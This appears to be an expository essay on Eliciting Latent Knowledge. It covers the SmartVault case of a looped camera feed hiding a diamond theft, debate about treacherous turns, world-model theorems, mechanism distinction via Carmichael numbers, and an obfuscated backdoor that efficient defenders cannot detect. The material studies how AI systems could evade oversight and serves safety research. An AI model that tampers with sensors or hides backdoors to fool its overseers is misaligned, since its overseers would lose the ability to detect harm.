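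Once the child exists, a lazy predictor might then stop tracking everything in the vault, including the sensors. It could forecast the footage by reusing its model of an undisturbed room. If asked whether the sensors had been tampered with, even the direct translator might answer no. Shimi considers this step plausible but is less sure of it than of the first.

The child AI adds a second obstacle, because predicting what it will do may be beyond the predictor's abilities even if the plan contains the child's complete design. In the two looped plans, the predictor could work out what happens to the diamond if it had an incentive to. With the child AI, rewarding the predictor for forecasting an accurate scale would provide that incentive but would not make the predictor more capable.

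The predictor must still have some reason to expect normal footage, so Shimi suggests asking a third question, whether the plan builds a child AI that could tamper with the sensors. He leaves the next step to the reader. Each time, some question seems to reveal the problem, but that question is one step further from the diamond.

Two steps do not prove that the regress continues forever, and Shimi does not claim that they do. Asking a more general question, why the footage looks normal, might stop the regress. Christiano and colleagues say this is the question they really care about. They want to distinguish the usual explanation, that the camera is recording an undisturbed diamond, from every other explanation. The AI would not have to describe the alternative. It could even say that the footage looks normal by chance, as long as it did not give the usual explanation when that was false.

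The child AI case is already suspicious if the question is whether the footage will look normal for the usual reason. The predictor expects normal footage because the child AI, a powerful machine, will ensure it, but the predictor doesn't know whether the child AI will guard the diamond or fake the picture. An honest answer would have to admit that the usual explanation might be wrong. It is difficult to find the reason for the prediction inside the predictor. If the predictor reuses its model of an undisturbed room, most of its computation may look the same as on a quiet night, and only the earlier step, where it decided that this model would do, reveals that the reason is different.

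### Can an AI exploit what it does not know?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted in the comments that a predictor could give false or useless answers in these cases, but questioned whether they were dangerous. ELK requires only that the AI not give an answer that it clearly knows to be worse than another. If the AI knows nothing about the diamond, a wrong answer does not violate this requirement. Shah's main point was that the AI also cannot use knowledge it lacks against anyone, and in particular cannot use it to carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is in a position to do harm. He also asked how the child AI came about, and why the AI equipped with an ELK solution had not applied safety techniques to the child AI's construction.

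Shimi replied that the predictor and the planner are separate in the ELK report. The planner could prepare the treacherous turn while the predictor had no representation of it. The predictor could have inferred it, but did not need to in order to make its forecasts.

Shah then asked what the planner was and how it was trained. He usually imagined a single network that does most of its computation in shared layers. Three small output parts, or "heads", draw on those layers. One predicts the readings, one chooses actions and learns from human feedback, and one is the reporter. The hope is that nearly all the relevant knowledge is in the shared layers, where the reporter can use it. To be safer, the developers could also give the reporter the planner head's activations, weights and outputs.

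Shimi agreed that his examples would not really apply to such a system. He concluded that he had shown ELK to be hard for people without access to the planner, and noted that the ELK report does not require such access. The report comes close to requiring it in a footnote, where Christiano and colleagues ask readers to picture the planner as a brute-force search over action sequences, and add that if the planner had learned components, they would want to elicit the knowledge of each one.

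Another commenter asked why a separate planner that selects plans using the reporter's answers would choose one that fools the predictor. Shah had instead imagined that the planner proposes actions, people use the reporter to understand the consequences, and their feedback trains the planner. He thought a separate planner was clearly hopeless in the worst case, because the planner knows how and why it chose its actions and the predictor does not. He compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the same difficulty for an overseer who is smarter than the agent it is judging, because while choosing an action, the agent may have thoughts that never occur to the overseer.

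Shah and Shimi assumed different sources of harm. Shah's reply works if the harm comes from a system that knows about the theft and makes use of it. Shimi's answer requires a planner that knows things the predictor doesn't. But a brute-force search can cause a theft that no part of the system knows about.

Suppose the best honest defense keeps the diamond on camera with probability 0.95, and a looped feed shows a diamond with probability 0.99. A search that scores plans by their forecast footage will choose a looped plan. The two looped plans have the same score, even though one of them unlocks the glass case and allows the theft. If the search breaks ties at random, half the time it will choose the plan that allows the theft.

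Sharing layers solves only part of this problem. If the planner head uses a fact to choose actions, the reporter may find that fact in the shared layers. But if people reward the planner for good-looking footage, the planner head does not need the diamond's location after midnight either, since both looped plans earn the same reward. Shah's design therefore offers some protection against a planner that uses facts the reporter cannot find, but it does not ensure that any part of the network represents the diamond's location. It gives more reason to expect the network to represent the looping, because the looping makes the plan score well.

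### "Need not" does not mean "will not"

A predictor that tracks the diamond all night can have exactly the same loss as one that stops tracking it at midnight, so training loss alone cannot determine which one the developers get.

There are reasons to expect a real predictor to keep tracking the diamond. It may use one general model of how objects and people move for every episode, and running that model past midnight requires no extra learning. To stop, it needs a way to recognize that the real readings will not return before the forecast ends. If it wrongly stops on a night when someone restores the feed at five, its forecast for the last hour may be badly wrong. Tracking the diamond also lowers its loss slightly if its targets occasionally include the scale.

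Tracking also takes memory and computation that the predictor could use for something else. Causal states are the simplest accurate summary of the past in the sense that they require the least memory. This does not imply that a trained predictor will merge histories, because a procedure that sorts histories into the right classes can be more complicated than one that simulates the whole room and remembers more than it needs. Gradient descent lowers the training loss and need not find the summary that requires the least memory.

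*Core assumptions of ELK* says the whole problem assumes that knowing about the diamond is useful to the predictor. It adds that a predictor might fail to use a concept even if the concept would help it. For example, a predictor that models the world atom by atom might never group stable clumps of atoms into objects.

Experiments on what trained networks retain can help show which outcome is more common, but an experimenter has to choose the test carefully. A variable that tracks the diamond on ordinary nights may describe something else after the thief loops the feed. The experimenter would have to run the predictor on both looped plans and look for an internal quantity that differs with the theft and is not just a copy of the command that unlocks the glass case. Changing that quantity and watching the forecast would not show whether it represents the diamond, because in an accurate predictor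 the real diamond should have no effect on the forecast after midnight. The experimenter could instead show that the quantity affects the forecast on an ordinary night, then check whether it still follows the real diamond once the recording is playing.

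## What theorems and experiments say a competent model must contain

We cannot determine from training loss alone whether a predictor will keep tracking the diamond after midnight. According to several theorems, any system good enough at its task must contain a model of the world. These theorems might help, but how much depends on what counts as a model. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Under Zhu's definition, a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. We therefore have to check which aspects each theorem covers, and whether they include a theft hidden by a looped feed.

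### Controllers that cancel disturbances

The internal model principle comes from control theory, the study of machines that hold some quantity at a target despite outside disturbances. Francis and Wonham proved the best-known version in the mid-1970s. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) states informally that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it must track.

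Suppose an air conditioner has to hold the vault at 18 degrees while heat leaks in at a constant but unknown rate $d$. Write $e$ for the error, meaning the number of degrees above the target, and $u$ for the cooling. In suitable units,

$$\frac{de}{dt} = d - u$$

If the cooling is proportional to the error, $u = ke$, the temperature settles where the cooling balances the leak, $ke = d$. This leaves a permanent error of $d/k$, which increasing $k$ shrinks but never removes. The designer can remove it by having the controller keep a running total $z$ of past errors and setting $u = ke + mz$. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, and then $mz = d$, so the controller contains a quantity that matches the leak. The part that stores $z$ could generate any constant signal. In this sense the controller contains a model of the leak, but not of where the heat comes from, because a warm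 machine and an open window that add heat at the same rate would produce the same $z$.

A regulator need not model disturbances that never affect the error. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* gives the simplest case: a system whose output is zero whatever signal arrives regulates perfectly but contains no model of the signals. Any version of the theorem therefore needs an assumption that rules such systems out. Francis and Wonham require regulation to continue despite arbitrary changes to the machinery the controller acts on. Sontag instead requires the output to reflect sudden changes in the input.

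Wonham requires the outside world to be detectable, which means that someone who watched only the controller's successive states could work out the state of the outside world. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, describes how to drop this requirement by replacing the outside world with its "observable factor". The post suggests treating two outside states as one if they would lead the controller through exactly the same sequence of its own states. A controller that regulates the camera picture would need to model whatever disturbs the picture, which doesn't include the theft once the thief has looped the feed.

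*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines one system as a model of another if some map sends the states of the modelled system onto the states of the model and respects how both change over time. The map may send many states of the modelled system to a single state of the model, so the definition allows states to be merged.

Baltieri and colleagues also question two of the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the controller does not respond to the outside world while it is on target. This fails for a controller that must keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin of error. The second is that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They find this hard to motivate, and without it their proof shows only that the controller models the whole system,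 including itself.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made a broader claim with a much simpler proof. In their setup, an event $S$ happens in the system, the regulator responds with $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. The regulator succeeds if it minimizes the entropy of $Z$, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

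Suppose that after some event the regulator chooses at random between two responses with different outcomes. Shifting probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcome probabilities more unequal, lowers the entropy. An optimal regulator therefore never randomizes between responses that lead to different outcomes. If several responses lead to the same outcome, we can keep one and discard the rest without changing the outcome. The result is a function $h$ that assigns one response to each event, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

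But a function can assign the same response to every input. Once the feed is looped, the picture at six will be the same whether the thief takes the diamond or leaves it, so a regulator of the picture need not act in either case. A regulator that never acts is then optimal and as simple as possible, and it meets Conant and Ashby's definition of a model even though it does not distinguish a theft from a night without one. They accept that some optimal regulators are not models in their sense, but only because those regulators are more complicated than necessary.

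The theorem also defines a good regulator by how predictable it makes the outcome, regardless of which outcome that is. A commenter on John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that never intervenes qualifies as good because the streets very predictably end up full of garbage.

In Wentworth's repair, the regulator first sees some data and keeps a summary. It later receives a second input, which in effect selects one of many games, and it must play that game using only the summary and the new input. The summary has to preserve a difference in the data if some later input would make the best play depend on it. The regulator therefore has to remember a theft only if the best play in some game it might face depends on whether the theft happened.

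Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the good regulator theorem that applies much more widely, including to artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. But this version uses a weaker notion of a model, one that an observer attributes to the system from outside and that may be trivial.

### Reading a model out of an agent's bets

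The next theorem applies only to agents that succeed at many different goals, which rules out a constant function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with some fixed probability, called a transition probability. The agent can see the state and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

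Someone gives the agent a goal, and it chooses actions to achieve it. The simplest goals are to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can also be sequences of these, and the number of steps in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal may offer alternatives as well, such as repairing a machine or else finding an engineer. The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth,

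$$P(\text{the agent succeeds}) \ge (1 - \delta) \times P(\text{the best possible agent succeeds})$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the agent does at least 90% as well as anything could.

To find a transition probability, one gives the agent a goal that amounts to a bet. Suppose an electric bolt on the vault door engages with probability 0.7 each time the system sends the command. The goal is to send the command ten times, unlocking the door in between, and the agent's first action commits it to betting either that the bolt will engage at most $r$ times or that it will engage more than $r$ times. For $r = 6$, the first bet succeeds with probability 0.35, so a good agent chooses the second. For $r = 7$, the first bet succeeds with probability 0.62, so a good agent chooses it instead. Someone who sees the agent switch between 6 and 7 can infer, without testing the bolt, that it engages about seven times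 in ten.

More attempts give a finer estimate. If $p$ is the true transition probability and $\hat p$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.075 at a depth of $n = 101$ and at most about 0.0075 at $n = 10{,}001$. Even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if it achieves some fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on long enough goals.

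The bound is much weaker for rare events. If $p = 0.001$, it allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A competent agent could treat an event that happens once in a thousand attempts as one that never happens, and camera failures and successful thefts may be that rare.

The result does not hold at depth 1. An agent that only has to reach a goal state at its next step needs to know which action is most likely to get there, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that one can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal at such goals.

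They also tested the method on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. They trained agents on records of random behavior in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, giving some agents longer records to make them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent still came within 4% of the best success rate on average. They repeated the experiment ten times, retraining the agents on different records.

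For the SmartVault, the theorem is more relevant to the planner than to the predictor. The predictor is trained to forecast readings, so it is already a model of them, and the question is what else it models. The planner has only one goal, good-looking footage, but the theorem requires a family of goals.

A model encoded in an agent's choices also does not by itself count as a representation in the sense used for the predictor, which required an internal quantity that the predictor uses and that takes little computation to read out. Richens and colleagues recover the model by giving the agent many hypothetical goals and observing what it does. They note that the agent's activations must contain the same information, because the activations determine its choices. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, or that the theorem shows what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

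### When the agent cannot see the state

The diamond is hidden from the vault's system, and Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended their theorem to agents whose only input is an observation that may depend on the state, and to agents that choose at random.

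The price is a looser bound and the requirement that $\delta$ be below one half. For goals of depth $2n + 1$,

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

The bound rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 for the earlier example, which had $p = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a depth of 101 (now corresponding to $n = 50$).

The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so even an agent that never knows where it is has to encode how the world works. In each bet, the agent needs knowledge only for its first move, which commits it to an alternative. To choose the likelier one, it has to know roughly what $p$ is. It then has to take a certain action in a certain state $n$ times, but it has no deadline, so it will eventually do this by wandering at random. Wandering is optimal because nothing the agent does can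 change how often the action leads to $s'$.

In such a world the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has done so, because the goals are still about the true states of the world, whatever the agent can see. Cifuentes suggests that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, since wandering would no longer be optimal. Stating the goals in terms of observations would be a larger change. With such goals, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions if all states look alike. Cifuentes leaves for future work the question of which transitions one can recover from an agent that is good at observation goals in general.

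### "Keep the diamond" and "keep the diamond on camera"

Suppose the thief takes the diamond on 60% of the nights when the case is unlocked and the feed is looped, and someone resets the vault each morning so the same situation can recur. We can offer an agent two kinds of bet about the next hundred such nights.

The first bet is on whether the thief will take the diamond on more than $r$ nights or on at most $r$. An agent that does at least 90% as well as possible must switch sides when $r$ is close to 60, so we can infer from its choices how often the thief succeeds, even though no camera will show the thefts. The second bet is on whether the screen will fail to show a diamond at six on more than $r$ nights or on at most $r$. The recording fails on 1% of nights whether or not there has been a theft, so a good agent switches when $r$ is about 1. We can infer from these choices how reliable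 the recording is, but nothing about the thief.

To be good at keeping the diamond, an agent must therefore encode facts about the diamond. It need not do so to be good at keeping the diamond on camera, which is the kind of goal the SmartVault's planner has.

We could try to train it on the first kind, but the theorem assumes the agent is already competent and does not explain how it became so. If nothing in its training depended on whether the thief succeeded, the agent could only guess at the 60%. Someone would have to check the pedestal on at least some of those nights and reward the agent accordingly. The owner can't see past the loop, so knowing that the agent is competent at keeping the real diamond is as hard as knowing whether the diamond is safe, and the theorem would be most useful to someone who had already solved that problem.

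The question about observation goals is open in general, but it is easy to answer when two worlds give the same probability to every sequence of observations under every sequence of actions. The thief might succeed behind the loop 10% of the time in one such world and 90% in the other. An agent that is optimal at observation goals in one world is also optimal in the other, so, as with merged inputs, nobody can tell from its choices which world it trained in.

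### What an agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses observation goals directly. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "switch on the lights, and the picture gets brighter". The probability that test $T$ gives that result after history $h$ is $p_T(h)$. The agent bets on whether the result will occur, the system carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if it bet correctly. Histories with the same $p_T(h)$ for every test $T$ share a predictive state.

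The agent's regret on a bet is the fraction by which its success probability falls short of the best possible. If the result has probability 0.9, an agent that always bets against it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, for a regret of $1 - 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.89$. Betting against the result only half the time halves the regret. When the bet is close to a coin flip, even an agent that always bets on the less likely result has almost no regret.

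Now suppose the agent's memory is in the same state after two different histories. It must then bet the same way after both, or randomize in the same way. If one history makes a result at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ likely and the other makes it at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ likely, the right bets are opposite, and the agent has to lose on at least one of them. Nayebi draws pairs of histories and tests at random from whatever the evaluation contains. If $q$ is the probability of drawing two histories that the agent's memory merges, together with a test on which they call for opposite bets by this margin, then

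$$\text{average regret} \ge q \times \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

Suppose that the tests include weighing the pedestal and that the scale shows the diamond's weight with probability 0.95 if the diamond is there and 0.05 if it is gone. Then $\gamma = 0.45$ and the fraction is about 0.47. If the evaluation pairs a theft with a quiet night and weighs the pedestal in 1% of its draws, an agent whose memory merges the two has an average regret of at least 0.0047. An agent with less regret than that must remember whether there was a theft in at least some of these pairs.

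The theorem does not imply that low regret forces memory to separate every pair of histories with different predictive states. Suppose the camera shows a diamond with probability 0.98 after a theft and 0.99 otherwise. The predictive states differ, but the right bet is the same in both cases, so an agent can merge the histories with no regret. Nayebi constructed two small environments in which every best bet is the same but some probabilities differ, proving that even perfect betting does not generally reveal the predictive state.

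Finer bets remove this gap. The agent chooses between winning if the test succeeds and winning a lottery with a known probability $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.985$, a perfect agent takes the lottery after a theft and bets on the picture otherwise, so its memory must separate the two. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries, someone can estimate the agent's probabilities with an average squared error of at most

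$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. For a perfect agent and a hundred lotteries, this is a typical error of at most 0.005. But an agent that wrongly takes the picture at $\lambda = 0.985$ has a regret of only about 0.005 on that bet, so an agent that is merely very good might still merge the histories.

A predictor trained on log loss is in a similar position to an agent facing every possible lottery, because it must give the probability itself rather than choose one side of a bet.

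### Histories that differ only in tampering

Some forms of tampering are harder for an agent to ignore than others. For example, a camera feed can show the diamond on its pedestal both on a quiet night and on a night when a thief has looped the feed. If the system switches on the lights, a live picture gets brighter but a recording doesn't. The two histories therefore call for opposite confident bets, so they belong to different predictive states. If such actions are common in the evaluation after the thief has looped the feed, an agent with low regret must remember the looping. This result requires enough variety in the vault's actions, but no special detector or scale.

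If the camera feed is looped on two nights and a theft occurs on only one, changing the lights doesn't alter the picture on either night. A test that distinguishes the two nights has to bypass the recording, by restoring the live feed or weighing the pedestal. Unless the evaluation includes such a test, an agent can merge the two histories with no regret. Nayebi states explicitly that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to draw distinctions that its goals never test.

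A screen that responds to every action exactly as the room would is a harder case still. Even the tampering then leaves the predictive state unchanged, so none of the bets the agent has to make depend on whether the screen is there.

The outcomes in the evaluation also have to vary enough. Nayebi assumes that some bets clearly favor one outcome and others clearly favor the opposite, because otherwise an agent that always makes the same bet does well without remembering anything. The vault comes close to violating this assumption. Successful tampering and good security both produce normal pictures, so an agent that always bets on a normal picture would rarely be wrong. Evaluators would learn much from an agent's success only if they chose tests whose results vary.

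These results set a lower limit on what a competent agent remembers. Nayebi also proved that two agents with vanishing regret must have equivalent memories on the histories in the evaluation, but this result assumes that neither remembers more than its bets require. If the SmartVault's predictor met that assumption, it would stop tracking the diamond at midnight. The theorems don't show that training produces systems that remember only what their bets require.

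### What trained networks keep

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from simple random processes. Each process has hidden states that determine which symbols are likely. An ideal observer who knew the process would assign a probability to each hidden state and revise these probabilities after every symbol.

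Shai and colleagues calculated the ideal observer's probabilities and looked for a weighted sum of the network's activations that reproduced them. For a process with three hidden states, the probabilities can be plotted as points in a triangle, where they form a fractal. The same fractal appeared in the activations, although the network was trained only to predict symbols.

Shai and colleagues also trained networks on a process that repeats three steps: a random bit, a second random bit, and then a 1 if the two differ or a 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so a network that represented only what it needed for its next prediction could treat both values of the first bit as the same. They found that the networks kept apart beliefs that call for the same next prediction, though the separation was spread over several layers and recovering it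 required combining their activations.

The experiment shows that networks can keep more information than their next prediction needs. But the first bit still affects the loss over the whole sequence, because the network needs it two steps later to predict the third bit. In the vault, the experiment gives some reason to expect a predictor to keep track of a theft from midnight onwards if its forecast runs until nine, because the camera will reveal the theft when the owner restores the feed at eight. It gives much less reason to expect this if the forecast ends at six.

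Keyon Vafa and colleagues found contrary evidence in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They reasoned that a network that has learned the true state of a world should use that state when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained networks on sequences, gave them a little further training on tasks that depend on that state, and examined how they generalized.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, but its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. When they searched for a simple formula that fitted these predictions, they got different wrong laws for different samples of solar systems. The network had learned to forecast orbits without learning a notion of force that it could apply to a new task.

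Their experiment with the board game Othello is closer to the vault example. A network that had learned to predict legal moves was then trained to reconstruct the board. Its reconstructions were often wrong, but they tended to allow the same next moves as the real board. The network seemed to group positions that required the same prediction, as a predictor might group two looped nights that require the same picture.

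This is consistent with the earlier finding that researchers could change a move-predicting network's predictions by flipping a tile in its internal representation of the board. A network may hold and use information about individual tiles while a small amount of further training draws mainly on a coarser grouping. This is a practical problem for training a reporter, which also has to learn a new task from limited examples. The reporter might learn the grouping that predicts the picture even if a more careful probe could find the diamond.

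Neither set of experiments isolates a fact that the input determines but no target depends on, which is what the theft becomes after midnight. A simple experiment could do this by starting each sequence with two random bits that have no effect on any later symbol. After training, one could test whether a weighted sum of the network's activations shows whether the bits match. No weighted sum of the bits themselves can show this, so success would mean the network had combined them. One would need to run the same test on an untrained network, since random layers can combine bits by accident. One could then make a later symbol depend on the match in 1 sequence in 1,000, then in 1 in 100, to see how often a fact has to matter before the network starts to represent it.

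## Facts that shape a prediction but cannot be read off efficiently

Once the thief has looped the feed, the forecast depends on the loop but not on the theft. In a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano questioned whether this dependence means we could find some sign of the loop in the predictor. He described how an honest plan and a tampering plan might lead to the same reassuring forecast for different reasons, with no efficient procedure for telling which reason applied.

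A procedure is efficient, in the sense used here, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Trying every possible divisor of a 600-digit number is not efficient, because it can take around $10^{300}$ steps. In Christiano's case, someone with unlimited computing power could detect the tampering from the plan alone.

### A test that 561 should fail

Christiano's example is the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a number $n$ is prime. Pick a whole number $a$ smaller than $n$, called the base, and see whether

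$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. For $n = 7$ and $a = 2$, $2^7 = 128$ leaves a remainder of 2. Most composite numbers (those with smaller factors) fail for some base. For $n = 15$, $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ leaves a remainder of 8, so 15 is not prime.

A few composite numbers pass for every base. These are the Carmichael numbers, which *Ghostbusting old factoring ideas* (2013) defines as products $n$ of different primes $p$ such that each $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$. The smallest is $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$, because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

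Fermat's little theorem explains why 561 passes. It says that if $p$ is prime and does not divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, $a^{560}$ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of the primes 3, 11 and 17 that does not divide $a$, so $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. If one of these primes does divide $a$, both remainders are 0. So all three primes divide $a^{561} - a$, and therefore their product, 561, does too.

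The prime 563 passes for a simpler reason. Its only prime factor is itself, and 562 divides 562. The test runs the same steps on both numbers and gives the same answer, but the explanations are different.

The factors of 561 affect the test's result even though the test never computes them. Replacing 17 with 19 gives $3 \times 11 \times 19 = 627$, which fails the test with base 2 because 10 does not divide 626.

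A stronger test, Miller-Rabin, exposes 561. It relies on the fact that, modulo a prime, only 1 and $-1$ have a square equal to 1. With base 2, compute $2^{560}$ and keep halving the exponent:

$$2^{560} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{280} \equiv 1, \qquad 2^{140} \equiv 67 \pmod{561}$$

The square of 67 is $4{,}489 = 8 \times 561 + 1$, so 67 squared is 1 modulo 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor $-1$ modulo 561, so 561 cannot be prime.

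One way to run the Fermat test on 561 is to compute $2^{35}$ modulo 561 and square it four times. The successive values are 263, 166, 67, 1 and 1. The computation therefore contains evidence that 561 is composite, but recognizing it requires knowing why a 67 followed by a 1 matters.

### From numbers to plans

Christiano's own version has sensors that usually show smiling faces because people are happy. The same comparison works for the SmartVault:

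| Testing for primes | Running the vault |
|---|---|
| A number | A plan |
| The Fermat test | The predictor's computation |
| The number passes | The forecast shows the diamond |
| The number is prime | The camera is filming an undisturbed diamond |
| The number is a Carmichael number | The plan tampers with the camera |
| A search for a passing number with some extra property | The planner's search for a workable plan |
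| The Miller-Rabin test | A procedure that detects tampering, if one exists |

Searching makes rare exceptions dangerous. Below 10,000, there are 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes the Fermat test for every base is prime more than 99% of the time. But suppose we search for a passing number between 10 and 10,000 whose digits add up to a multiple of 3. Every such number is divisible by 3, so none is prime, and the only one that passes is 561. Similarly, if the vault's budget rules out every honest defense but allows a looped feed, a search for a plan with a good forecast will return the looped feed.

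If no efficient procedure can detect tampering, a better training loss for the reporter will not help. Christiano points out that gradient descent cannot find an efficient procedure that does not exist, however much the loss would reward it. Studying the predictor's internals has the same problem. Even the direct translator would have nothing it could translate with a reasonable amount of computation.

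### Can we always distinguish two mechanisms?

The Miller-Rabin test exists, so prime numbers illustrate the problem but are not a real instance of it. In 2022, ARC hoped that there were no real instances. It conjectured that whenever two sufficiently different mechanisms can produce the same output, some efficient procedure can determine which one produced it on a given input. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) calls this task "mechanism distinction". Mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that arise for unusual internal reasons, depends on it.

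Christiano took the conjecture seriously because he thought it would be odd for structure to affect a computation's output while remaining undetectable. He also knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody knew how to tell apart.

He found neither reason very strong. Some calculations do reveal that a structure exists without revealing the structure itself. Suppose two guards must each cover a different door. Make a grid with a row for each guard and a column for each door. Put a random number wherever the guard has the key and a zero wherever he doesn't:

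$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ c & d \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{determinant} = ad - bc$$

If both guards have keys only to the first door, then $b$ and $d$ are zero, so the determinant is zero too. If some assignment works, the determinant is almost certainly not zero. The same method works for a thousand guards, but the determinant doesn't show who should cover which door.

The lack of counterexamples is also weak evidence, because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for other mathematicians to look for one. The conjecture is also very broad, since it would apply to every circuit and have consequences for number theory and the study of dynamical systems as well as for neural networks.

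Even if a discriminator always exists, finding it may be hard. People had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they found tests that reliably catch Carmichael numbers. Christiano saw no obvious way to turn the Fermat test into one of these stronger tests automatically. He wanted an instruction, such as "randomize these parts of the test", that would take less information to specify than the Fermat test itself. If such an instruction existed, learning the stronger test might be no harder than learning the weak one.

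His most promising candidate was a randomized version of the AKS test, which replaces the number $a$ with the expression $a + X$, where $X$ is an unknown. If $n$ is prime, $(a + X)^n$ equals $a + X^n$ modulo $n$. For example, $(1 + X)^3 = 1 + 3X + 3X^2 + X^3$, and the middle terms vanish modulo 3. Modulo 4, $(1 + X)^4$ still has the middle term $2X^2$, so 4 is composite. Setting $X^r = 1$ for some small $r$ keeps the calculation short for large numbers.

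Christiano guessed that there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the general conjecture is false, tampering might still be detectable, but a solution would have to use something more specific about tampering.

### A backdoor that no efficient defender can detect

The most relevant theorem since then concerns backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analysed a game between an attacker and a defender:

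1. The attacker chooses a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker builds a second function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but agrees with $f$ on all but a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description. With unlimited computing power, the defender almost always wins if $\varepsilon$ is small enough relative to how complicated the functions are. But if the functions are circuits of reasonable size, there is an attack against which an efficient defender can do essentially no better than guess.

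The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose output bits look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker removes the part of the key that determines the bit at $x^*$, hard-codes the opposite bit, and scrambles the circuit with an obfuscator. The defender cannot find the hard-coded bit there. Even a defender who knew where it was could not tell that it was wrong, because either bit looks equally plausible without the full key.

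This does not fully refute the 2022 conjecture, because any particular backdoored circuit has a simple discriminator, which checks whether the input is $x^*$. But the theorem shows that no efficient general method can discriminate given only the circuit, and a discriminator that nobody can find is no use to the vault's owner.

The theorem is conditional on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and of efficient obfuscators. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI used a machine-checked proof to refute a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This refutation does not contradict either of the theorem's assumptions, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be too slow to count as efficient.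 One-way functions would be impossible if P equaled NP, but that question remains open. The case for obfuscators is less secure, because it rests on a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai whose hardness assumptions a sufficiently fast algorithm could still break.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in the backdoor paper that ordinary training is unlikely to produce that exact construction, but they think a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense. They also note that a defender with the original key could win easily by computing the right bit and comparing. A network's developers have something similar to that key, because they can record how training built the network.

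For simpler functions, looking at the mechanism can be enough. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. If the inputs are random bits, only about one in a billion reaches a given answer 30 questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve such a deep answer, so the defender can check the depth. But looking for unusual behavior in each part separately can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every gate receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time. No gate looks suspicious by itself, but rewriting the formula in another form exposes the backdoor.

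### From distinguishing mechanisms to explaining them

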